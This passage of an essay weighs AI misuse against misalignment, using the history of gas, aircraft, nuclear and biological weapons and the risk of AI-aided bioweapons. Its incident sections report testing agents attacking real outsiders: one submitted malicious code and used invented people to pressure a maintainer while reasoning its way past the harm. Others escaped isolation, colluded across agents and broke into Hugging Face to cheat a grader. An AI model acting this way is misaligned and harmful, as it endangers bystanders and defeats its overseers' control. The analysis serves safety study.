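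| An agent breaks rules to finish a task | The user | It kept the goal and broke the limits | Misalignment over means, or malfunction if it was an honest mistake |
| An agent with orders to do harm does more than its orders | The user, then the system | Up to a point | Misuse up to the orders, misalignment beyond them |

The terrorist's case is still misuse even if an AI agent does all the work, including writing the plan, buying the materials and coordinating the attack, because the agent is carrying out his purpose.

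When a model persuades somebody to act for it, a person does the harm, and the event looks like an ordinary crime from outside. The L.A. Times columnist who traces everything an AI does back to human activity would find a human here too, but that person is the instrument. If nobody gave the model the aim that the persuasion served, preventing the next case means changing the model, since it can find another person. If a swindler told it to do the persuading, the case is misuse. Tool AI offers little protection here, because persuasion needs only output that people read.

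An agent that breaks rules to finish a task resembles a builder who bribes an inspector to get a house ready on time. The client wanted the house but not the bribe. This kind of rule-breaking can be hard to distinguish from a malfunction. A self-driving car that runs a red light because the sun blinded its camera has malfunctioned. If it detected the light and drove through to arrive on time, it has done something worse, even if the crash is identical. To tell the two apart, investigators need to know what information the system had and how it used that information.

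When an agent exceeds its orders, we can separate misuse from misalignment by asking what a perfectly obedient system would have done. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to lock a hospital's files for ransom, and the agent also shuts down the power company to increase the pressure. The locked files result from misuse and the blackout from misalignment, though a court might reasonably blame the criminal for both. This test fails when the orders are vague. An agent told to do as much damage as possible can hardly exceed its instructions, even if it chooses every target itself.

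### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise in which it set several AI agents the goal of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, researchers ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took action against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected cybersecurity partners.

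In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being watchful.

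AISI blamed its own design as well as the model. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to see the models' full capabilities. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because until then nobody had thought that necessary. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. This error explains part of the behavior, but the agent did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed.

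The agent overstepped to finish its task, and nobody at AISI wanted what it did. The absence of a written rule makes little difference, just as the builder's client need not explicitly forbid bribery. It remained unclear whether the agent had made an honest mistake. During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a made-up character in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the incident was closer to a malfunction.

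Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the agent's summary of its own work from just before the attack, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. They also asked the model separately what it thought of the situation.

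After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside the exercise, but it kept attacking. With 16 additions, it attacked in all 25 runs. The facts alone had not stopped it. It usually stopped when the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, though it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that Mythos 5 and other models gave for thinking the maintainer was fake. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers now have one. Another was that no responsible exercise would point an agent at a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. In some answers, Mythos 5 cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released it in June of that year.

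All of these arguments favored letting the attack go ahead. If the model had been honestly confused, it should also have made some mistaken arguments against the attack, but the researchers found no clearly invalid ones. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was completing the assigned task. That makes the incident less like a malfunction and more like misalignment. The evidence is limited because it comes from simulations and relies heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify. But ignorance doesn't easily explain why the model's actions differed from its answers.

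In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic's first public comment, on the need for a broader discussion of how to test such agents safely. Anthropic's own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed in October. It reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and notes that the safeguards on its general-release models were off. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

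The two organizations largely agree about Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why Anthropic's newer models behave better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may more often recognize that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

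### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI set the goal in the other incident. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, to find out how capable its models were. It had not realized how many of the tasks might be impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

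OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

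According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's live systems, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. The harm was limited, and nobody seems to have been hurt. OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when its staff traced suspicious activity to the agents during an earlier round of the same test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. According to OpenAI's report, which contradicts Singal's account, staff noticed suspicious activity from the July attack on the 19th and contacted Hugging Face the next day.

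The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in how the automatic grader worked, so they could fool it into passing tasks they already believed were impossible. Either way, the agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test, and their written reasoning showed they knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical.

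Some of the agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the other agents cheat. Wijk and colleagues describe these agents as taking the risk for the good of the "collective". OpenAI had asked each agent to solve a task, so an agent that gives up its task for the group is doing more than taking a forbidden shortcut to its assigned goal.

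OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". It blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely give up, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. It also found that cheating had become more common during training because some of it had earned rewards. OpenAI says the tendency to break into other systems during the test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and setup its customers get. That figure comes from the company's own preliminary work, but it fits the UK finding that a plain instruction had a large effect.

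The Breakthrough Journal writers give much the same account and conclude that the agents were not acting of their own volition. They may be right, but misalignment doesn't require volition or consciousness. A guard dog that has learned to bite the postman has an aim its owner did not want. Knowing how the dog learned to bite is useful for retraining it, but doesn't make the bites any less harmful.

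Who started the attack made no difference to Hugging Face's first response, but it made a large difference to everything after that. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and said it had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. At that point, as Ngo says, a gang's agent and a runaway test would have looked alike. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes a statement in which he concluded that no company can make AI safe by working in secret. He is unlikely to have said either thing about a criminal gang.

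Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping the year's incidents together. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and that the shared failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. That may be the most useful description for a security engineer because it explains why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but it doesn't explain why they attacked anyone.

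### Who chooses the goal

The distinction between tool and agent holds only as a scale, from goals the user chose to goals the system chose. The terrorist with the obedient model is at the user's end. The car to Albany is a little further along, because its passenger chose the destination but left the car to work out what "as fast as possible" allowed. Malfunctions are in the middle because neither the user nor the system is aiming at the harm, as when an army trusts a faulty identification and bombs a school.

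Mythos 5 was past the middle of the range between tool and agent. It kept the goal AISI had given it, but it chose a means AISI would have forbidden and justified continuing with bad reasons. The Hugging Face agents were further along, most clearly those that sacrificed their own tasks to help the others. A system at the far end would pursue goals no person gave it and resist anyone who tried to change them. No incident of 2026 came close to that, so the case for fearing such a system must rest on argument and on smaller signs of misalignment.

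Some cases have no single place on the scale. The agent that exceeds its criminal orders moves along it partway through the crime, and Bob and his business system both achieve their goals while the rest of the world suffers. A case's position also doesn't indicate how many people die. An obedient model at the near end could help kill millions, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face, well towards the other end, stole some code and passwords.

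## What the history of misused tools shows

People who expect humans to do terrible things with AI usually argue from history. They reason that people have misused powerful tools before, so they will misuse AI too, and the harm will match its power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes roughly this argument. It opens its chapter on malicious use with a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, retells a nuclear near-disaster of 1962, and warns that AI is about to become as destructive as nuclear weapons.

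Misuse here, as with AI, means deliberate harm, including acts that the people responsible thought justified, such as bombing enemy cities. The usual examples are gas, aircraft, nuclear fission and microbiology. They are a biased sample because people pick them for the harm they did and leave out technologies such as refrigeration, which also changed the world but has hardly any victims.

### Poison gas

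Chemists isolated chlorine in 1774, and by the 1890s factories were making it cheaply for bleach. On 22 April 1915 the German army released it near Ypres in Belgium, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers by 1918, roughly 1% of the war's military dead. Armies soon had working masks, and changes in the wind made gas unreliable.

In the Second World War, the powers fighting in Europe held large stocks of gas but hardly used them in battle, partly because each side expected the other to retaliate with gas. Governments did use gas on people who could not retaliate, including Italy in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Iraq on Kurdish villagers in the 1980s, and Syria in its recent civil war. The worst case was Nazi Germany, where the SS murdered around 900,000 people with gas at Auschwitz, mostly using a commercial pesticide. That is about ten times as many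 as all the armies of the First World War killed with gas.

Small groups have done far less. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) describes an Iraqi insurgent network that hired two chemists, one after the other, to make chemical weapons. Both were incompetent. The Islamic State did produce mustard gas in 2015, when it controlled Mosul and had plenty of money, but the gas was of poor quality and Leitenberg found no reported deaths from it.

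### The bombing of cities

Anyone who judged the airplane by its first decade, or even by its first war, would have greatly underestimated how many people it could kill. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. Eight years later an Italian pilot threw small bombs by hand at Ottoman camps in Libya, apparently without killing anyone. German airships and bombers killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. On one night in March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people.

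Fear of retaliation had protected soldiers from gas, but it did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities for years. The main limits on the bombing were air defenses, the cost of building bombers and training crews, and finally Germany's surrender.

Aircraft are also the only one of the four technologies that a small group has used to kill thousands of people. On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into buildings in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. They did not have to invent, build or buy the aircraft. The plot cost about $900,000 in today's money, according to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025).

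### Nuclear fission and the near-misses

The interval between discovery and use as a weapon was shortest for nuclear physics. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Estimates of the deaths by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since then, although the United States and the Soviet Union together had some 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986.

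Part of the explanation is physical, since a bomb needs material that only a large industry can make. Just nine states have nuclear weapons. Leitenberg asked four or five weapons experts, who agreed that a small group would struggle to build a bomb even if given the material. Between the superpowers, the main restraint was that each could still strike back after a surprise attack. But luck also played some part, and two incidents show how much depended on individual officers.

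On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft forced the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, low-flying planes and cannon fire close to the boat. He thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. This account comes from the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington that has collected the crew's recollections.

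Hendrycks and colleagues tell a more dramatic version, in which the captain and the political officer had both consented to the launch and any other submarine would have fired. The Archive's account doesn't say that both men consented, and it puts the launch several steps further off, though it is still alarming that one of those steps was a blocked stairway.

The other incident took place on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet early-warning center and the system reported five missiles coming from the United States, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Petrov judged it a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. A satellite had registered sunlight on the tops of clouds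 as a launch, RFE/RL reports. Calling Petrov the man who saved the world, as people often do, may overstate his role. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that retaliation required confirmation from several sources, according to RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov*, so his superiors might not have retaliated even if he had passed the warning on.

Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) reject the idea that deterrence alone explains the decades without nuclear war in *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the think tank Chatham House. They found at least 13 cases since 1962 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*. The Lancet commission's list, which starts in 1948, has 21. These counts mean little without an estimate of how near each case came. If each of 13 incidents had a 1 in 100 chance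 of ending in a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all of them was 88%, but at 1 in 10 it was 25%. The B-59 case shows how hard it is to tell which chance is closer to the truth, even when several of the crew have described what happened.

### Microbiology, the Soviet program and Aum Shinrikyo

Robert Koch showed in 1876 that a bacterium causes anthrax. About forty years later, German agents used it to infect horses and mules bound for the Allied armies. In China in the 1930s and 1940s, Japan's army killed some 3,000 prisoners in experiments and spread plague and other diseases among civilians. Estimates of the total dead range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

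The largest biological weapons program killed few people. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and a year later it set up a secret organization to make them, disguised as a civilian drug company. The program employed tens of thousands of people, and Righetti cites an estimate that it cost $35 billion. Its best-known victims were more than 60 Soviet citizens who died in 1979 after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used the organization's weapons in war. One likely reason is that, as CeSIA's textbook chapter *Misuse Risks* points out, a pandemic may be useless to a state because it spreads slowly and kills indiscriminately, presumably including the attacker's own people.

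The cult Aum Shinrikyo did want to kill indiscriminately. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert the apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it on. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, traces the last change to 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes.

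That year its members drove trucks around two American naval bases, an airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, spraying what they believed was a deadly toxin. Nobody fell ill, not even a member who had fallen into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned. In 1993 the cult tried again with anthrax and may have killed some birds and pets. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

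Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never had a dangerous strain of either microbe, but he also lists several later steps at which it would probably have failed anyway. The head of the biological work had trained on viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria. About a dozen leaders did much of the work themselves, even driving the trucks, and they exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The police were remarkably lax, but occasional arrests frightened the cult into shutting its laboratories.

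Money was not the problem. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, more than sixty times the cost of the September 11 attacks. It had more success with chemistry, where a trained person can follow a recipe. Its two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people and sickened thousands. (Counts for the subway differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured, while *Aum Shinrikyo*, an account of the attack and its aftermath, gives 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, of whom nearly 1,000 needed a hospital.)

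The exception to this incompetence came in autumn 2001, when someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and news organizations, killing five people. The FBI's suspect, who died before trial, worked at the country's leading biodefense laboratory. Leitenberg considers this case extremely important because the sender already had a dangerous strain and the training to handle it, which Aum and al-Qaeda lacked.

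### States, small groups and what held them back

| Technology | First attack | Time since the invention | Worst toll by a state | Worst toll by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial chemistry | 1915 | About 20 years after cheap mass production | About 900,000 (Auschwitz) | 12 or 13 (Tokyo, 1995) |
| Aircraft | 1911 | 8 years | About 100,000 in one night (Tokyo, 1945) | Nearly 3,000 (United States, 2001) |
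| Nuclear fission | 1945 | Under 7 years | 110,000 to 210,000 (Hiroshima and Nagasaki) | None |
| Microbiology | 1915 | About 40 years | Tens of thousands or more (China, 1930s and 1940s) | 5 (United States, 2001) |

States at war carried out all of the first attacks, and states caused nearly all of the deaths. Small groups followed much later, if at all. Seventy-nine years passed between the gas attack at Ypres and Aum Shinrikyo's first deadly use of sarin, and ninety between the first bombs dropped from planes, in Libya, and September 11. Bennett, who reviewed the historical cases for a study of nuclear risk, finds no known case in which a non-state group came close to using a nuclear weapon.

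In these histories, the harm also did not match the power of the tool. The Soviet germ program and the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War contained the most powerful weapons ever made, but they killed far fewer people than a pesticide did. The death toll depended on whether anyone able to kill on a large scale also wanted to. States that could have killed hundreds of millions risked losing their own cities, and the few groups that had nothing to lose lacked the necessary skill in microbiology.

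That separation between ability and intent has been very fortunate, but there is little evidence that it will last. According to Bleek, Aum and the sender of the letters are the only groups or individuals outside governments known to have tried to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, and one of the two had a working weapon. Righetti reports the usual explanation, that people seldom try because it is so difficult. If it became easier, more people might try, and more of them would succeed.

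However, experts have a poor record of predicting such attacks. After Tokyo and the anthrax letters, several prominent Americans forecast a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Leitenberg noted in 2018 that none had come, and he rated the threat at the time as very low for all four kinds of weapon. He has been a skeptic for decades, but so far he has been right. However, he was writing before anybody could ask an AI system for help. The central dispute about AI and biological weapons is whether such help removes the barrier that stopped Aum.

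### One person's reach

A popular version of the historical argument estimates how many people one person could harm with the weapons of each era. CeSIA's chapter puts the number at about 5 with a rock in the Stone Age, about 100 with a bomb a few hundred years ago, and about 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. It calls this trend exponential, adds that a nuclear winter could now harm almost five billion people, and suggests that AI could make it possible to harm everyone.

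The meaning of "one person" changes partway through this series. The caveman throws his own rock, but the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, and a president gave the order to use them. If we count deaths that a person ordered, we have to count them in earlier centuries too. Genghis Khan's armies probably killed millions of people with bows and swords. In 1994, the organizers of the genocide in Rwanda caused more than 500,000 deaths in about a hundred days, and many of the killers used machetes and clubs. Nuclear weapons mainly let a ruler kill faster, and with far fewer willing helpers at the moment of attack.

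Among people acting alone, the highest death tolls are in the low hundreds. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns. A pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner in the Alps in 2015 killed the 149 others on board. A man who set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, in 2003 killed 192, and fire is older than any of the technologies in the table. The number of people a lone killer can kill has grown since the Stone Age, but far from exponentially, and modern inventions explain only some of the growth.

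Extending this history to AI requires an assumption. CeSIA says that if AI overshadows all earlier tools, it could harm all of humanity. That is true, but it doesn't follow from the history of rocks and bombs. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, makes a more careful case. He asks whether science will one day find "recipes for ruin", cheap, simple instructions that an ordinary person could follow to cause a catastrophe. He knows of none today but expects that somebody will eventually find one, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He admits that this view rests largely on intuition, and that people with different training have different intuitions. In his view the danger is a sudden jump, so the flat record of lone killers would be little comfort.

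### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the best-known statement of this worry, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't un-invent a technology.

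Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of fission. Suppose that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have found the same trick. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries. Sooner or later, extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. Nobody knew in advance that real bombs would be so much harder to make.

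Misuse could be catastrophic even if very few people want to cause mass destruction. If one person in ten million would destroy a city given the chance, a world of eight billion contains 800 of them. A weapon also doesn't have to be easy to make if a single use could bring down civilization. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities would survive if such bombs were possible. If the same five people could make a disease that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

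Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop small groups, no authority can make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives, with a few who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or an economic decline of more than half that lasts over a decade.

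Even without fanatics, a black ball could give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, so that ordinary frightened leaders would use it. It could also lead millions of people to each do a little damage, as fossil fuels do, but with far worse results. Or it could carry a danger that nobody suspects until too late. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false. Whether it's true matters because his proposed remedies, much stronger policing and global government, are drastic.

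In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn metaphor treats invention as a random draw, when engineers build each technology on earlier ones in steps that others can follow. Researchers could therefore map which lines of work lead somewhere dangerous and avoid them. He also objects to treating the number of people who want to destroy the world as fixed. Totalitarian rule creates some of them, he argues, so heavy surveillance might increase their number.

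The point about surveillance is strong, but it counts more against the remedy than against the hypothesis. The map is less convincing, because finding out exactly where a dangerous technology lies can take much of the work needed to create it, and a good map would also help people who want to misuse the technology. Nielsen suggests a different correction: whether a ball is black can depend on which ones were drawn before it. A missile is less of a threat if its target already has a working shield, and a virus is less of one if people are already immune. Governments therefore have an option besides watching everybody, but this doesn't show that there is a defense against every black ball.

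### The bias of survivors

Bostrom says that humanity has so far avoided by luck a "black ball", meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Ćirković replies that luck is notoriously hard to prove. One reason is that only survivors can examine the record. If there were a hundred copies of the world in 1945, and half of them had an all-out nuclear war before today, the record in the other fifty would still show no such war.

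If such a war kills everyone, all the people who later look back live in the 50 peaceful worlds and see a perfect record, although the chance of peace was 50%. If the war kills 60% of people, roughly the toll in the worst famine simulations, the 50 ruined worlds still hold 40% of their population, and about 71% of the people looking back see a peaceful past. If the war kills 1%, that share is barely above 50%.

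So the bias hardly affects the histories of gas and bombing, because many people survived to record them. It makes the nuclear record look somewhat safer than it was. For extinction, the bias could be total, in which case the fact that humanity has never gone extinct would be almost no evidence about the risk. Philosophers disagree about this. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed her own death, yet she has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival may be ordinary evidence that the danger was low.

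Secrecy also distorts the record. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost 40 years, and their draft report to Moscow left it out. The true scale of the Soviet germ weapons program became clear only after the country collapsed. Other close calls are probably still secret.

### From past tools to AI

People already misuse AI, as was easy to predict. CeSIA describes criminals who use it to write convincing fraudulent emails and to imitate voices. If AI follows the pattern of earlier tools, the worst misuse will come from governments, probably during a war or against people who cannot hit back. Terrorists get more attention in this debate than their record justifies.

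One good reason to expect small groups to matter more this time is that an AI model is a file. Once somebody publishes or steals it, a group like Aum could be running it within days, provided it could get the computers. Gas works, bomber fleets and uranium plants are expensive and hard to hide, which is why decades passed before anybody but a state could kill with gas or aircraft, and why only states have ever been able to do so with nuclear bombs.

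History doesn't set an upper limit on how bad misuse could get. The Italian pilot's hand-thrown bombs were no guide to the burning of Tokyo, and nobody could have worked out the death toll at Hiroshima from the history of poison gas. AI is also hard to compare with earlier weapons because it doesn't explode or infect anyone. To kill large numbers of people, it has to work through something else, such as a virus, a power grid or an army. Its worst case as a tool therefore depends on what those things can do and how much easier AI makes them to use. People have to study each of them separately to find that out.

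We can learn even less from history about an AI that sets its own goals, because people chose the targets for the gas, bombers and anthrax. Nielsen thinks the distinction between obedient and disobedient AI matters less than people suppose, because an obedient superintelligence controlled by Aum Shinrikyo could do as much damage as a disobedient one. He is right about the amount of damage, but nearly everything that held people back in the four histories depended on human weaknesses or judgment. Leaders feared retaliation, cultists lied to their guru and panicked about the police, and Arkhipov and Petrov stayed calm. There is no particular reason to expect an AI with its own aims to share those weaknesses or that judgment. Mercenaries and generals who turned on the rulers they served might be a closer precedent, though they still had human weaknesses and judgment.

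## Biological weapons: the strongest case for misuse

Biology provides the strongest case for fearing misuse. A virus copies itself, so a single release could in principle kill people all over the world, and making one doesn't require a uranium plant or a fleet of bombers. *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* ("x-risk" means existential risk) gives the plainest statement of how AI could add to this danger. It is a 2024 outline from AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI. Its main author, Katja Grace, also came up with Bob and his business system.

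The argument is that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anybody developed them, and that AI endangers humanity because it will speed up their development and put them within reach of many more people. This leaves out a step, because somebody would also have to use the weapons. AI Impacts includes that step in another version of the argument, which resembles Bostrom's urn and adds that some people and groups would like to destroy humanity, or would risk destroying it to achieve something else.

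The conclusion is about existential risk, but an epidemic would be comparable to nuclear war if it killed tens of millions of people. Each premise is easier to defend for an epidemic of that size than for one that kills everybody.

### How many people a disease can kill

Natural diseases have already killed as many people as some nuclear wars would. Covid killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021, according to World Journal's *蓋茲示警*. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million out of a much smaller world population, and smallpox killed some 300 million in the 20th century before vaccination ended it.

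Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder and global health philanthropist, argued in 2017 that a deliberate epidemic could be worse than a nuclear war. In remarks quoted by Vice, he said that people firing missiles would probably stop after killing 100 million, but smallpox would not stop. In Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels* (2026), the journalist Annie Jacobsen describes a US Defense Department chart that ranks nuclear weapons as the most destructive and biological weapons as a close second. She considers biological weapons the greater threat overall because they are much easier to get.

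These are reasons to take the premise seriously, but they don't show that anybody can make such a weapon. No deliberate release on record has killed nearly as many people as those natural epidemics. Anthrax, which both Aum Shinrikyo and the sender of the 2001 letters used, does not normally spread from person to person. People also react to an epidemic by staying at home, isolating the sick and developing vaccines. In a report on the risk from lone attackers, Righetti expects about 2.5 million deaths if an attack sets off an epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

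There is good reason to think a man-made epidemic could kill millions, and natural epidemics have killed tens of millions. Gates now talks about a billion deaths, far more than any known epidemic has caused.

### Whether AI speeds up the attack more than the defense

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI has already passed alarming milestones in biology. One of his examples is Evo 2, a model that works with genetic code much as a chatbot works with text. Researchers trained it on about 15,000 genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and it then generated new genomes that produced working viruses. These viruses do not infect people, and making one is far from causing a human epidemic. But the result shows that AI can help design new viruses as well as explain existing knowledge.

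Gates goes much further. According to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Calls AI Self-Regulation 'Insane,' Rebuking Trump*, he said in September 2026 that designing a new pathogen used to take the resources of a state but that small groups with the latest AI tools can now do it. Two weeks later Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, gave biological weapons more weight than any other misuse of AI but described the threat as "not yet realised" (quoted in Watson, 2026, *Bill Gates Fearmongers "Grim" AI Cyberattack Surprises*). McCallum knows more than Gates about what terrorists are doing, although MI5 could miss a small group that had not yet tried anything.

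AI Impacts itself raises the main objection, which is that if AI adds brainpower to every kind of research, it should also speed up work that protects people, such as designing vaccines and drugs. AI Impacts also points out that many other technologies speed up science, and that AI isn't clearly worse in this respect.

The objection is a good one, but attackers gain more from speed than defenders do. Even if an AI system designs a vaccine in a day, defenders still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people while the disease spreads. Stockpiled masks and better ventilation would help from the first day, but somebody has to pay for them before an emergency. Moulange thinks too little money goes into this kind of defensive technology.

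### What experts said about better models

There is more evidence on access than on any other part of the argument. Much of it comes from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. (Large language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%.

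They then asked how that estimate would change if AI systems gained each of thirteen abilities. One was to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert estimated that this would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%, five times the original estimate. A few of the other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

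OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, ran the comparison in April 2025. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute thinks models have probably also reached another of the abilities, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

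The 1.5% figure is better read as experts' answer to a hypothetical than as a measurement of the present annual risk. After o3's result was public, the institute asked 77 other forecasters much the same question about 2028, and their median was 0.3% again, even though the new question's definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Perhaps the second group gave the test less weight, or perhaps people raise their estimates when a question draws their attention to a particular danger.

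The 0.3% doesn't cover only misuse either. In the later survey, "human-caused" explicitly includes accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory trying to develop a vaccine. AI Impacts lists such accidents as a separate danger, since AI may lead more people to work with powerful technologies.

### The trial with 153 novices

The later survey accompanied an experiment by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates what AI can do in biology. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete three basic tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. The virus they had to produce is harmless. The organizers supplied the materials but very little instruction. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from the summer of 2025, some of them without their biological safeguards.

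In surprising results published in February 2026, 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares these results with the 77 forecasters' predictions.

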